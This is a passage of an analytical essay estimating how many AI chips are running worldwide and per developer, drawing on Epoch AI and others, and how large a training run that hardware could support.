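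At $3 billion a month, deliveries would total $11 billion by the end of October. That would buy about 3,700 racks at about $3 million each, Zitron's price for the earlier GB200 version. The racks would hold 264,000 chips and need about 520 MW. Each month's $3 billion buys about 72,000 chips. Amazon and Nvidia plan to install two million more Nvidia chips at AWS in 2027 and 2028, or about 83,000 a month, so Amazon is buying chips almost as fast as it plans to install them. The stock therefore looks more like a few months' buffer than a surplus, but Amazon can install it on schedule only if the power arrives on time. According to Xataka, AWS no longer expects to catch up with demand in 2027.

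### Is half of the hardware idle?

Zitron's claim covers far more hardware than Amazon's warehouses hold. Half of the $560 billion in sales he counts is $280 billion, and the Amazon racks would be 4% of that even if none of them were running. He attributes between $50 billion and $100 billion of the idle chips to Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that it had chips "sitting in inventory" that it could not plug in. With *The Guardian*, Zitron also obtained data showing that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips, worth around $50 billion. If he is right about the idle chips, Microsoft has at least as much hardware idle as in use.

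Ordinary shipping and installation could account for a good part of Zitron's $280 billion. Cumulative spending grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. If cumulative spending doubles in a year to $560 billion, a one-quarter delay would leave 16% of the hardware waiting, or roughly $90 billion, and a two-quarter delay would leave 29%, or about $165 billion. Zitron's figure is 1.7 to 3 times those amounts. For half of the hardware to be waiting, every chip would have to wait a full year, more than twice as long as Huang's estimate.

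Several of Zitron's supporting calculations contain mistakes. In his May article he converts 2.96 GW of IT power into "around 284,600 H100 GPUs", which he thinks is too many for the Microsoft sites he could find. That is 10,400 watts per GPU, about the power of a server with eight H100s. The correct figure is around two million GPUs. This is close to the 2.2 million he later reported for Microsoft, which weakens his earlier doubts about the company's claims.

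Zitron also doubts that Microsoft added a gigawatt in one quarter, because he thinks its depreciation rose too little. Depreciation is the yearly cost a company records as its equipment ages, and it starts only when the equipment enters service. But the quarterly rise he uses, $400 million, was Google's, and Microsoft's was $969 million. On his assumptions of a six-year life and $50,000 a chip, that rise implies $23 billion of equipment, or 465,000 chips. With servers and networking, they would need 0.97 GW, almost exactly what Microsoft claimed. The match is partly luck, since some of the rise must have come from buildings and ordinary servers, but the depreciation figures don't disprove the claim.

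Other errors by Zitron understate the evidence for his own argument. He treats a chip's rated power as its whole IT load, so he calculates that three million Blackwell chips need 3.6 GW when they need about 6.3 GW. In *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, he estimates that the chips Nvidia sells in a quarter draw 1.6 GW and need at least 1.95 GW in total. Epoch AI's multiplier would raise that total to 4 GW, about twice as much power as he thought the industry had to find. He probably made the same mistake in his estimate of 1.993 GW for Microsoft's 2.2 million chips, which allows only 906 watts a chip. He describes the fleet as mostly H100s and H200s, and 2.2 million of those would need 3.2 GW of IT power. The estimate's agreement with Bloomberg's figure of 2 GW is therefore only weak support for it. If Bloomberg's figure includes servers and networking, Microsoft didn't have enough power for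 all 2.2 million chips.

His lowest estimates of running capacity are hard to believe. In May he wrote that he would be surprised if more than 3 GW had come online in two years. OpenAI reported adding 1.3 GW in 2025 alone, and its estimate for Anthropic implies that Anthropic added about 1.1 GW. If he were right, Google, Meta, xAI and everyone else would have added at most 0.6 GW over the two years. OpenAI had an interest in impressing investors with its own figure, but no obvious reason to exaggerate a rival's.

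Company accounts show spending well ahead of installation. In the quarter that Zitron examined, combined depreciation at Microsoft, Google and Meta rose by about $1.95 billion, equivalent to $47 billion of new equipment depreciated over six years. The three companies plan to spend an average of $135 billion a quarter in 2026. Part of the gap is spending on buildings, land and unfinished sites. Depreciation also falls when older equipment reaches the end of its accounting life, which offsets some of the increase from new equipment. Both effects are hard to measure from outside the companies, so the gap could also include a large stock of chips waiting to be installed.

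Epoch AI argues that a lasting shortage of places to install chips would soon lead companies to buy fewer of them. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a chip that spends a year in a box loses roughly a quarter of its value to newer models. But buyers may worry more about losing their place in the queue. Business Insider attributed Amazon's early purchases to competition for scarce Nvidia chips, and the emails show that Amazon planned to keep buying early while some sites lacked power. Epoch AI's argument is a good reason to doubt that half the world's hardware will stay idle for years, but a much weaker reason to doubt a backlog of three or four quarters, because companies that expect power next year can reasonably keep buying.

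After the Amazon report, Zitron accused Nvidia of "channel stuffing", or pushing more stock onto buyers than they need. TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason* treats the theory cautiously. The emails show that Amazon bought early, but not that Nvidia forced it to.

Rental prices help to rule out weak demand as the reason chips sit idle. The price of renting an H100 rose 45% between December 2025 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*, which would be very odd if nobody wanted to use the idle chips. The rise is what one would expect if many chips were waiting for electricity, since customers would then compete for the ones already running. But it also fits a market in which nearly all chips are running and demand has grown faster than supply, which is how SemiAnalysis's founder,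 Dylan Patel, describes it to Kantrowitz in *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*. High prices therefore don't show whether Zitron or Epoch AI is right.

Most reports of construction delays don't reveal how many of the chips already sold are sitting idle. Goldman Sachs expects only half of planned data-centre capacity to materialise in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*. SemiAnalysis disputes similar claims about 2026. It says most of the supposedly late projects were early announcements, often without financing or equipment orders, and that it had never expected them before 2028. Cancelling such a project leaves no chips idle if nobody has bought any for it. Morgan Stanley's forecast, cited by Singh (2026) in *Explained*, is more worrying. It predicts that American data-centre developers will be short of 32 GW, or 34% of what they need, through 2028. If chip makers keep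 delivering regardless, the backlog of chips waiting to be used will grow.

### An estimate of the operating stock

The best-supported range for the end of 2025 remains 12 to 16 million H100e, and about 14 million is a reasonable central figure. The top of the range assumes that chips start running within three months of the recorded sale, which is faster than Huang's account suggests. The bottom assumes a delay of up to six months, which leaves room for Huang's four to five months and another month or two between sale and arrival. Every later estimate based on the operating stock is an eighth lower with 14 million than with 16 million.

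Zitron's share would give a much lower figure. If half of the spending had gone on chips that were idle at that date, more than half of the computing power would have been idle, because the newest chips deliver the most computing power per dollar. In the extreme case where all the waiting chips were Blackwells and all the running ones were H100s, only about a third of the computing power would have been in use. The operating stock would then have been between 7 and 10 million H100e. The evidence on installation times makes such a backlog unlikely for the end of 2025, but doesn't rule one out in late 2026, when power seems to have become a tighter limit.

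If the sold stock reaches 45 to 53 million H100e by the end of 2026, the same delays of one or two quarters would leave 30 to 42 million running. Owners short of electricity could also switch off H100s and use the power for GB200s, which do about 1.8 times as much computing per watt. The sold stock would not change, but some of the unpowered chips would be old ones. H100 rents are still rising, so few owners have much reason to do this yet.

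Metered electricity use would be a useful test of these estimates. Under Epoch AI's shorter delay, the running chips would have needed about 25 GW at peak at the end of 2025, and Zitron's share would lower that to 15 to 18 GW. Meters record actual consumption rather than peak demand, so the comparison also requires a good estimate of how heavily the running chips are used.

Inventory figures in company accounts are easier to obtain but can mislead. A chip waiting at Nvidia or a server maker counts as that company's inventory. If Amazon takes delivery of a rack before it can run it, the rack moves from the supplier's inventory to Amazon's property. Falling supplier inventories therefore don't prove that more chips are running.

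The most direct evidence would be the date each batch of servers enters service, which companies already track to calculate depreciation. If Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta each published the value of the AI servers they own but have not started to depreciate, separately from unfinished buildings, the total would settle most of the dispute.

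## How much computing power each developer can use

About 14 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, but no developer could train a model on more than a fraction of them. A company can only use chips that it owns, rents or receives from its parent company, so its next model is limited by the chips available to it.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much computing power each developer can use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from these companies and others. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips, but Google and Meta also need chips for advertising, recommendations and (at Google) cloud customers. Epoch AI therefore tracks ownership and use separately, in *Introducing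 the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

It isn't always clear which chips a developer "uses". Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and this may take up to a quarter as many chips as OpenAI itself has. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI can't move them to research. But it counts the chips on which cloud companies serve Anthropic's models, roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them.

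How much computing power a developer can rent also depends on the companies it rents from. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs".

### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), gave 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. To convert these figures into H100e, Epoch AI has to decide what the gigawatts cover and which chips they supply.

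Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant the power of whole buildings. It also allows for small errors in the 1,900 MW figure. After both adjustments, its central estimate is about 1,950 MW.

OpenAI doesn't publish a list of its chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of types as Nvidia's sales outside China, after allowing for the delay between sale and first use. It also assumes that old chips stay in the fleet, because OpenAI mostly rents on multi-year contracts. These assumptions imply that OpenAI had about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell at the end of 2025.

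| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,900 MW × 0.99 × 1.04 | about 1,950 MW |
| Hopper | 1 H100e ÷ 1,453 W | 688 H100e per MW |
| Blackwell | 2.53 H100e ÷ 2,090 W | 1,211 H100e per MW |
| Both, at 1.48 to 1 | (1.48 + 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 W + 2,090 W) | about 945 H100e per MW |
| Total | 1,950 MW × 945 | 1.84 million H100e |

That is about 680,000 Hoppers and 460,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its estimate is about 6% lower partly because it includes some A100s, which are from the Nvidia generation before Hopper and have about a third of an H100's speed.

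Much of that range comes from the power figure, since IT power could be from about 1,440 to 2,290 MW after Epoch AI's adjustments. The mix of chips adds to it, because the longer chips take to install, the fewer of those OpenAI added in 2025 were Blackwells. Uncertainty about installation time alone could make the estimate 17% lower or 16% higher. Epoch AI's 14% allowance for networking and other equipment matters about as much. The true figure could be as low as 0%, which would give 2.0 million H100e, or as high as 35%, which would give 1.5 million. Rounding in the 1.9 GW figure changes the estimate by only about 2%.

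If OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings, the total would be lower. Epoch AI doubts that OpenAI meant this, because technology companies usually quote IT power and because the total would be "just over 1 million", which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low. The second argument is weak because the total falls that low only if a building uses 1.7 times as much power as its computers, the least efficient end of Epoch AI's range. At the more typical ratio of 1.35, the total is about 1.3 million, which is still inside the interval.

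Applying the method to the earlier disclosures gives 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 384,000 a year later. OpenAI's electrical power grew 9.5 times in two years. Its computing power grew faster, about 17 times, because newer chips do more computation per megawatt.

### The check from cloud spending

Epoch AI's other estimate starts from what OpenAI paid to rent computing power, reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025:

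H100e = spending per year ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

The spending figure in the formula has to be the annual rate at the end of the year. If OpenAI's bill grew steadily, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of December 2025. At that rate, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.64 million H100e implies a price of about $1.70 an hour for each H100e. At the same price, the full-year bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.1 million H100e, which is OpenAI's average over 2025.

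| H100e (90% interval) | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The agreement for 2025 is useful because the two methods rest on different evidence. The spending estimate doesn't depend on whether the 1.9 GW includes cooling, so a serious misreading of the power figure is now less likely. It is still possible, because a true total of 1.3 million would also fit the spending interval. Comparing the methods also can't reveal errors they share, such as leaving out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models.

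The match is also closer than the uncertainty in the estimates would suggest. If both intervals are right and the errors are independent, the two estimates should typically differ by about 20% and come within 6% of each other only about one time in six. The 32% gap for 2024 is less unusual.

Part of the 2024 bill is also a guess. Epoch AI used press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. But the accounts spread the cost of research over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Assuming three years would raise the bill to $7.8 billion and widen the gap between the methods.

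Epoch AI prefers to estimate OpenAI's computing power from its power capacity rather than its spending, because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the end of each year, whereas a yearly bill has to be converted into a year-end rate. OpenAI's computing power grew 4.5 times in 2025 according to the power method, but only 3.2 times according to the spending method, which is barely faster than the world's stock grew.

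OpenAI's leaked accounts are a rough check on the $16.3 billion. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. That is about $17 billion, but some of it may have paid for things other than computing power, and OpenAI also rented from other companies.

### Weaker evidence: Anthropic and Google DeepMind

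The figure of 1.4 GW for Anthropic's power comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Epoch AI thinks Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about half of this power. They provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's other chips. The blended rate of 865 gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the memo's power figure is right.

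Anthropic's power was supposedly 74% of OpenAI's, but its spending suggests a lower figure. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which is 42% of OpenAI's bill. Anthropic has since filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing that gives $7.3 billion for the year, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. That raises the ratio only to 45%. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and that its chips may be cheaper to rent.

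Spending figures from the prospectus can test the timing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Forlini puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion. That leaves about $3.35 billion for the first quarter, an annual rate of $13.4 billion. At the $1.70 an hour implied for OpenAI, that would rent 900,000 H100e. Renting 1.19 million would require an hourly price of $1.29 or less. Anthropic could plausibly have paid that little for Trainium and Google chips on long contracts, but the lower half of Epoch AI's interval now looks more likely than the upper half. The total can't be very low, because a single Amazon campus built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e.

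The estimate for Google DeepMind is a share of a share. Epoch AI starts with roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69% of them, or 3.42 million, were running. Half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind's Gemini models use some of that half, because business customers reach them through Google's cloud, and some of the half that Google keeps for itself. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's shares at 35% and 57%:

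3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) = about 1.6 million H100e

The two percentages are mostly guesswork, and the 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. SemiAnalysis attributed about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training and research alone. If half goes to the cloud business, only 10% is left for search, advertising, maps and consumer use of Gemini, which is hard to believe. One of the figures may be wrong, or they may measure different things, since Google hasn't said whether the half refers to chips, electricity or money.

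For Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI takes about half of Meta's running chips and adds a small amount of rented capacity. SpaceXAI is the easiest case because its known data centres hold nearly all its chips. These are the Epoch AI estimates for all five at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
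| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

### Research and inference

A developer can't put all of these chips into training without shutting down its products. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on inference, so research and development made up about 74% of the total. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models, according to Epoch AI. The figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter of the year.

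In 2025 research and development took about $8 billion of the $16.3 billion, or half. If OpenAI divided its chips in the same proportions as its spending, its research and development capacity grew from about 280,000 to 870,000 H100e in a year, while inference capacity grew from about 100,000 to 870,000. Research and development capacity therefore only tripled, while the total grew 4.5 times. The slower rate is more relevant to forecasting what OpenAI can train, unless the company is prepared to turn customers away.

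Anthropic's compute split has moved the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%, up from about 52%. The 66% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's half, because it includes Anthropic's staff running Claude models, which is inference.

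Anthropic told investors that it treats its compute as one shared resource and that customers want more than it can supply. It could therefore move chips from serving customers to a training run, but it would lose a lot of revenue. In the second quarter, it earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on all compute, and several times that for each dollar it spent on compute for serving customers.

### How much room the leaders have to grow

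The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, 16 million H100e were running worldwide, and the five developers had 38% of them. If the delay is two quarters, 12 million were running worldwide. The longer delay also reduces the number running at Google and Meta, which lowers the five developers' total to about 5.65 million, or 47%. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half therefore holds with either delay, although larger shares for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory could overturn it.

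Other companies' language models use some of the remaining compute, as do recommendation systems and models for images, sound, biology and robotics. Leading developers can expand faster than the chip industry for as long as they can take over capacity from these other users. If the leaders' computing power grows by a factor of a each year and the world's by a factor of w, then:

years until the share rises from S₁ to S₂ = ln(S₂ ÷ S₁) ÷ ln(a ÷ w)

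Epoch AI's illustration assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power, and that their computing power quadruples each year while the world stock triples. The formula then gives 4.8 years for their share to reach 80%. For all five developers, which start at about 42% if 14 million H100e were running, it gives 2.2 years. Both results are extremely sensitive to the two growth rates.

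| Leaders' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | From 20% to 80% | From 42% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 4.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 3.2 times | 3 times | 21 years | 10 years |

The 2.5 figure is close to the growth that chip sales imply for 2026. The 3.2 figure is OpenAI's growth in 2025 according to the spending method, so the answer changes from five years to more than twenty depending on which estimate of its 2024 fleet is used.

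The headroom is also small compared with how fast these companies have been growing. If OpenAI and Anthropic could take over every other AI chip in the world, they would have five times as much computing power as now. At fourfold annual growth, they would reach that in 14 months anyway. In practice they can't take most of those chips, because other companies have committed much of the capacity to long contracts or need it for profitable products. Meta, for example, would be reluctant to give up the chips it uses to choose advertisements.

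Epoch AI calculates that once the headroom runs out, continued fourfold growth would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It doubts this is feasible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A slowdown wouldn't stop progress, since even constant spending adds chips and each new generation is better than the last.

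### What changed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leaders, seem to have gained share quickly this year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI in May put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year. If their new capacity is as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, they would together have 11 to 13 million H100e. The world would have 30 to 42 million running, so their combined share would be between 25% and 45%. Under the steady growth in Epoch AI's illustration, it would reach only 27% by then.

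Estimating the number of chips from spending has become much less reliable for 2026, because rents have risen and some deals are very expensive. For example, SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month. The chips are probably Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Applying OpenAI's 2025 price of $1.70 to the same bill would give an estimate of 740,000 H100e. Anthropic's compute costs quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but its number of chips may have grown considerably less.

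Announced contracts are even further from usable capacity. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April that the company had secured more than 10 GW in the United States, including over 3 GW in the previous 90 days. The 10 GW was over five times what OpenAI had running four months earlier, and suppliers had yet to build much of it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), most of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is for computing, but only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. The $70.7 billion is a better guide to the near future, and it is still about three times Anthropic's second-quarter spending rate.

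Some of the changes in developers' computing power in 2026 came from renting out existing chips. In May SpaceX rented Anthropic all of its first large data centre, with about 280,000 H100e, and part of its second. By the middle of the year SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks 1.1 million of these remained for SpaceXAI, and the Google deal will reduce that further. The agreements Anthropic signed with SpaceX between May and October give it access to up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Either company could therefore decide within a few months to return several hundred thousand H100e to SpaceXAI, without changing the world total.

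## The largest training run the hardware could support

Once the number of chips is known, the last part of the chain of estimation gives the largest training run:

C = N × P × u × T

N is now the number of H100e working on the run only. As before, C is the run's size in FLOP, P the H100's peak speed, u the utilisation and T the length in seconds.

Take a developer that can give one run 1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025 (1.74 million H100e on about 1,950 MW) work out at 892 H100e per megawatt, so a gigawatt of similar chips is 892,000 H100e. At 30% utilisation for 100 days:

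892,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds = 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That total assumes 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic it would be half as large, 2.3 × 10²⁷. The 100-day run would cost about $3.6 billion at the $1.70 an hour that OpenAI seems to have paid per H100e in 2025.

The result is proportional to every input, so the inputs that matter most are those with the widest plausible range.

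| Input | Example | Plausible range | Run size over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1 GW | 0.5–2 GW | 2.3 × 10²⁷ to 9.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Length | 100 days | 60–260 days | 2.7 × 10²⁷ to 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Utilisation | 30% | 20–40% | 3.1 × 10²⁷ to 6.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Arithmetic | 8-bit | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2.3 × 10²⁷ to 4.6 × 10²⁷ |
| H100e per MW | 892 | 688 (all H100s) to 1,211 (all GB200s) | 3.5 × 10²⁷ to 6.2 × 10²⁷ |

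The size of a training run depends mostly on its power and length, both of which the developer chooses. The top of the power range is roughly all the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Utilisation is the easiest input to get wrong, because engineers measure it against the peak speed for whichever number format they use. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, mostly in 16-bit arithmetic. That works out to 41% of the chips' 16-bit peak but only 20% of their 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 41% by the 8-bit peak would give an estimate twice the run's actual size. An 8-bit run is also unlikely to reach 41% of the 8-bit peak, because some of the calculation has to stay in more precise formats and doesn't speed up. The example therefore uses 30%.

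### How long a run can usefully last

Progress in chips and algorithms limits how long a training run should last, as Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues explain in *The longest training run* (2022). A developer could enlarge a run by letting it continue for years, but a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms can finish at the same time with a better model.

Suppose a developer wants the best model it can get by a fixed deadline. If it trains for L years, it has to start L years before the deadline, with the chips and methods of that date. If those improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to:

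L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar improves at a rate of 0.281 a year, doubling every two and a half years. That rate alone would make the best length 3.6 years, and faster improvement would shorten it.

| What grows while the developer waits | Best length |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 3.6 years |
| The same, plus better algorithms | 1.2 years |
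| Computing power per dollar and budgets | 9.1 months |
| All three | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

Adding chips during a training run lengthens it because the developer no longer has to wait for a bigger budget before starting. The developer can't change its algorithms as easily, because the training method is mostly fixed at the start. Sevilla and colleagues added the 10.2-month case only in May 2026, and their main limit of 14 to 15 months still comes from the simpler case without growing budgets.

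Their estimate of algorithmic progress came from image recognition and was probably too low for language models. Epoch AI later redid the calculation with algorithms improving threefold a year and computing power per dollar growing 1.35 times a year, and found a best run length of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. At those rates, money spent on training in July buys twice as much as in January, so a 12-month run that starts in January and a 6-month run that starts in July achieve about the same by the end of the year. An 8.6-month run ending at the same time does only about 6% better than either.

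The ideal length of 8.6 months is a weak guide to what any particular company will do, because a developer can miss it by a long way without losing much. By the same formula, a 100-day run achieves 71% of what the ideal run would, and an 18-month run achieves 70%.

The limit is slightly different for a developer that already has its chips, because waiting to start a run brings only better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the best length for a run is about 11 months. It is 17 months if they improve twofold a year and 7 months if they improve sixfold. In 11 months, the 1 GW run would reach 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

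*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the theory against actual runs and disputes it. A reply to the post still defends a limit of about a year, but concedes that developers mostly weigh the progress they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. That seems to describe companies' decisions better, and it usually favours shorter runs. Uncertainty about future budgets also favours shorter runs, and so does renting chips, because a company that rents can wait and then use more chips for less time.

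Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. Developers would then need more or faster chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, its growth would slow to about 2.9-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer.

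### How many chips can work on one run

Using more chips can shorten a training run only up to a point. In each training step, the chips pass a batch of data through the model's layers, calculate how to change the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce its errors, and make the changes. The layers have to run in order, and the next step can't start until the changes are made.

Within a step, developers can divide the work by giving chips different parts of the batch, different layers, or different pieces of the same layer. In "sparse" models, each piece of data passes through only some of the specialised sections, called experts, and chips can hold different experts. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how far combining these methods can scale training.

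Smaller pieces of work require more data movement for the same amount of arithmetic. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. To avoid idle time, the tables of numbers it multiplies need to be roughly 900 rows by 900 columns or larger. If they are cut smaller, the chip sits idle until data arrives from its memory or from other chips.

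The work in a larger training run has to be split into smaller pieces. A run with 100 times the compute needs 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time. But under the "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the best use of that compute is a model with only 10 times the parameters, trained on 10 times the data. The rule calls for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of data per parameter. On Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions, such a model can keep only about 12 times as many chips fully busy.

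A bigger batch would let more chips share the work of each training step, but beyond a "critical batch size" the extra data barely improves the step's changes to the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with a million times as much compute would have a critical batch size only 10 times as big.

A three-month training run on H100s could reach an estimated 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for ordinary models, or 7 × 10²⁸ for sparse ones, before utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. These figures are for servers of eight H100s joined by Nvidia's fast NVLink connections, with a slower network between servers. Better networks would raise the limits considerably.

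| Three-month run on H100s | Ordinary model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Past the threshold, adding chips still speeds up training as long as the bottleneck is the amount of data moving between them, but each chip does less work. If utilisation is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of chips, 16 times as many chips do eight times as much work in the same time.

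Delays set a harder limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, however many chips share it. A model with 100 layers needs 400 of these in sequence for each training step, which takes 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run can fit 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on 8.8 quadrillion tokens, the right amount for 440 trillion parameters. That run would use about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding chips would not allow a larger one in the same time.

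All these figures are rough. The simpler equations behind them depend on the squares of the batch size, the number of layers and the length of the run, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider them accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. If the critical batch size grows with the cube root of compute, as researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found, the efficiency threshold rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³. The model is also too optimistic because it leaves out chip failures. When Meta trained its OPT model, failures kept it from running 128 servers for more than a day or two at a time, according to Sevilla and colleagues.

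None of this was the main obstacle for the hardware of 2025. Reaching 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months at 30% utilisation takes over 4 million H100e, more than twice OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year. The threshold starts to matter if OpenAI and Anthropic each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, as outside forecasts suggest. Even then, a longer run would largely avoid the problem, because by the simpler equations, extending the run from three months to 8.6 months raises the threshold about eightfold.

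### Training across several sites

The example's 892,000 H100e is almost twice what Amazon's campus for Anthropic held at the end of 2025, so a 1 GW run would probably have needed more than one site then. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site in June 2025 had 300,000 H100e, so at that pace the record would have passed 892,000 around May 2026.

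Developers have already trained models across multiple sites. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Google DeepMind reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 on several supercomputers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, which it released in 2025. Neither case shows how far apart the sites can be or how much efficiency the developer loses. But training across sites has worked for models that were among the largest of their time, so counting only the biggest single site would underestimate the largest possible training run.

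Distance alone is a surprisingly weak limit on the size of a training run. Each site can work on its own part of a batch and exchange results with the others once per step. Epoch AI considered data centres across the United States on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round the loop, and each exchange needs two trips, so it takes about 110 milliseconds. About 240 million exchanges could fit in a 300-day run. With 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

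The capacity of the connections matters more. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, one exchange through a single 51.2-terabit-per-second switch takes about five seconds, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is still more than six times the compute in the 1 GW example. Developers can also install many switches and fibres in parallel, at a small cost compared with that of the chips. Epoch AI expected connections to be 80 to 400 times as fast by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

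### Data and reinforcement learning

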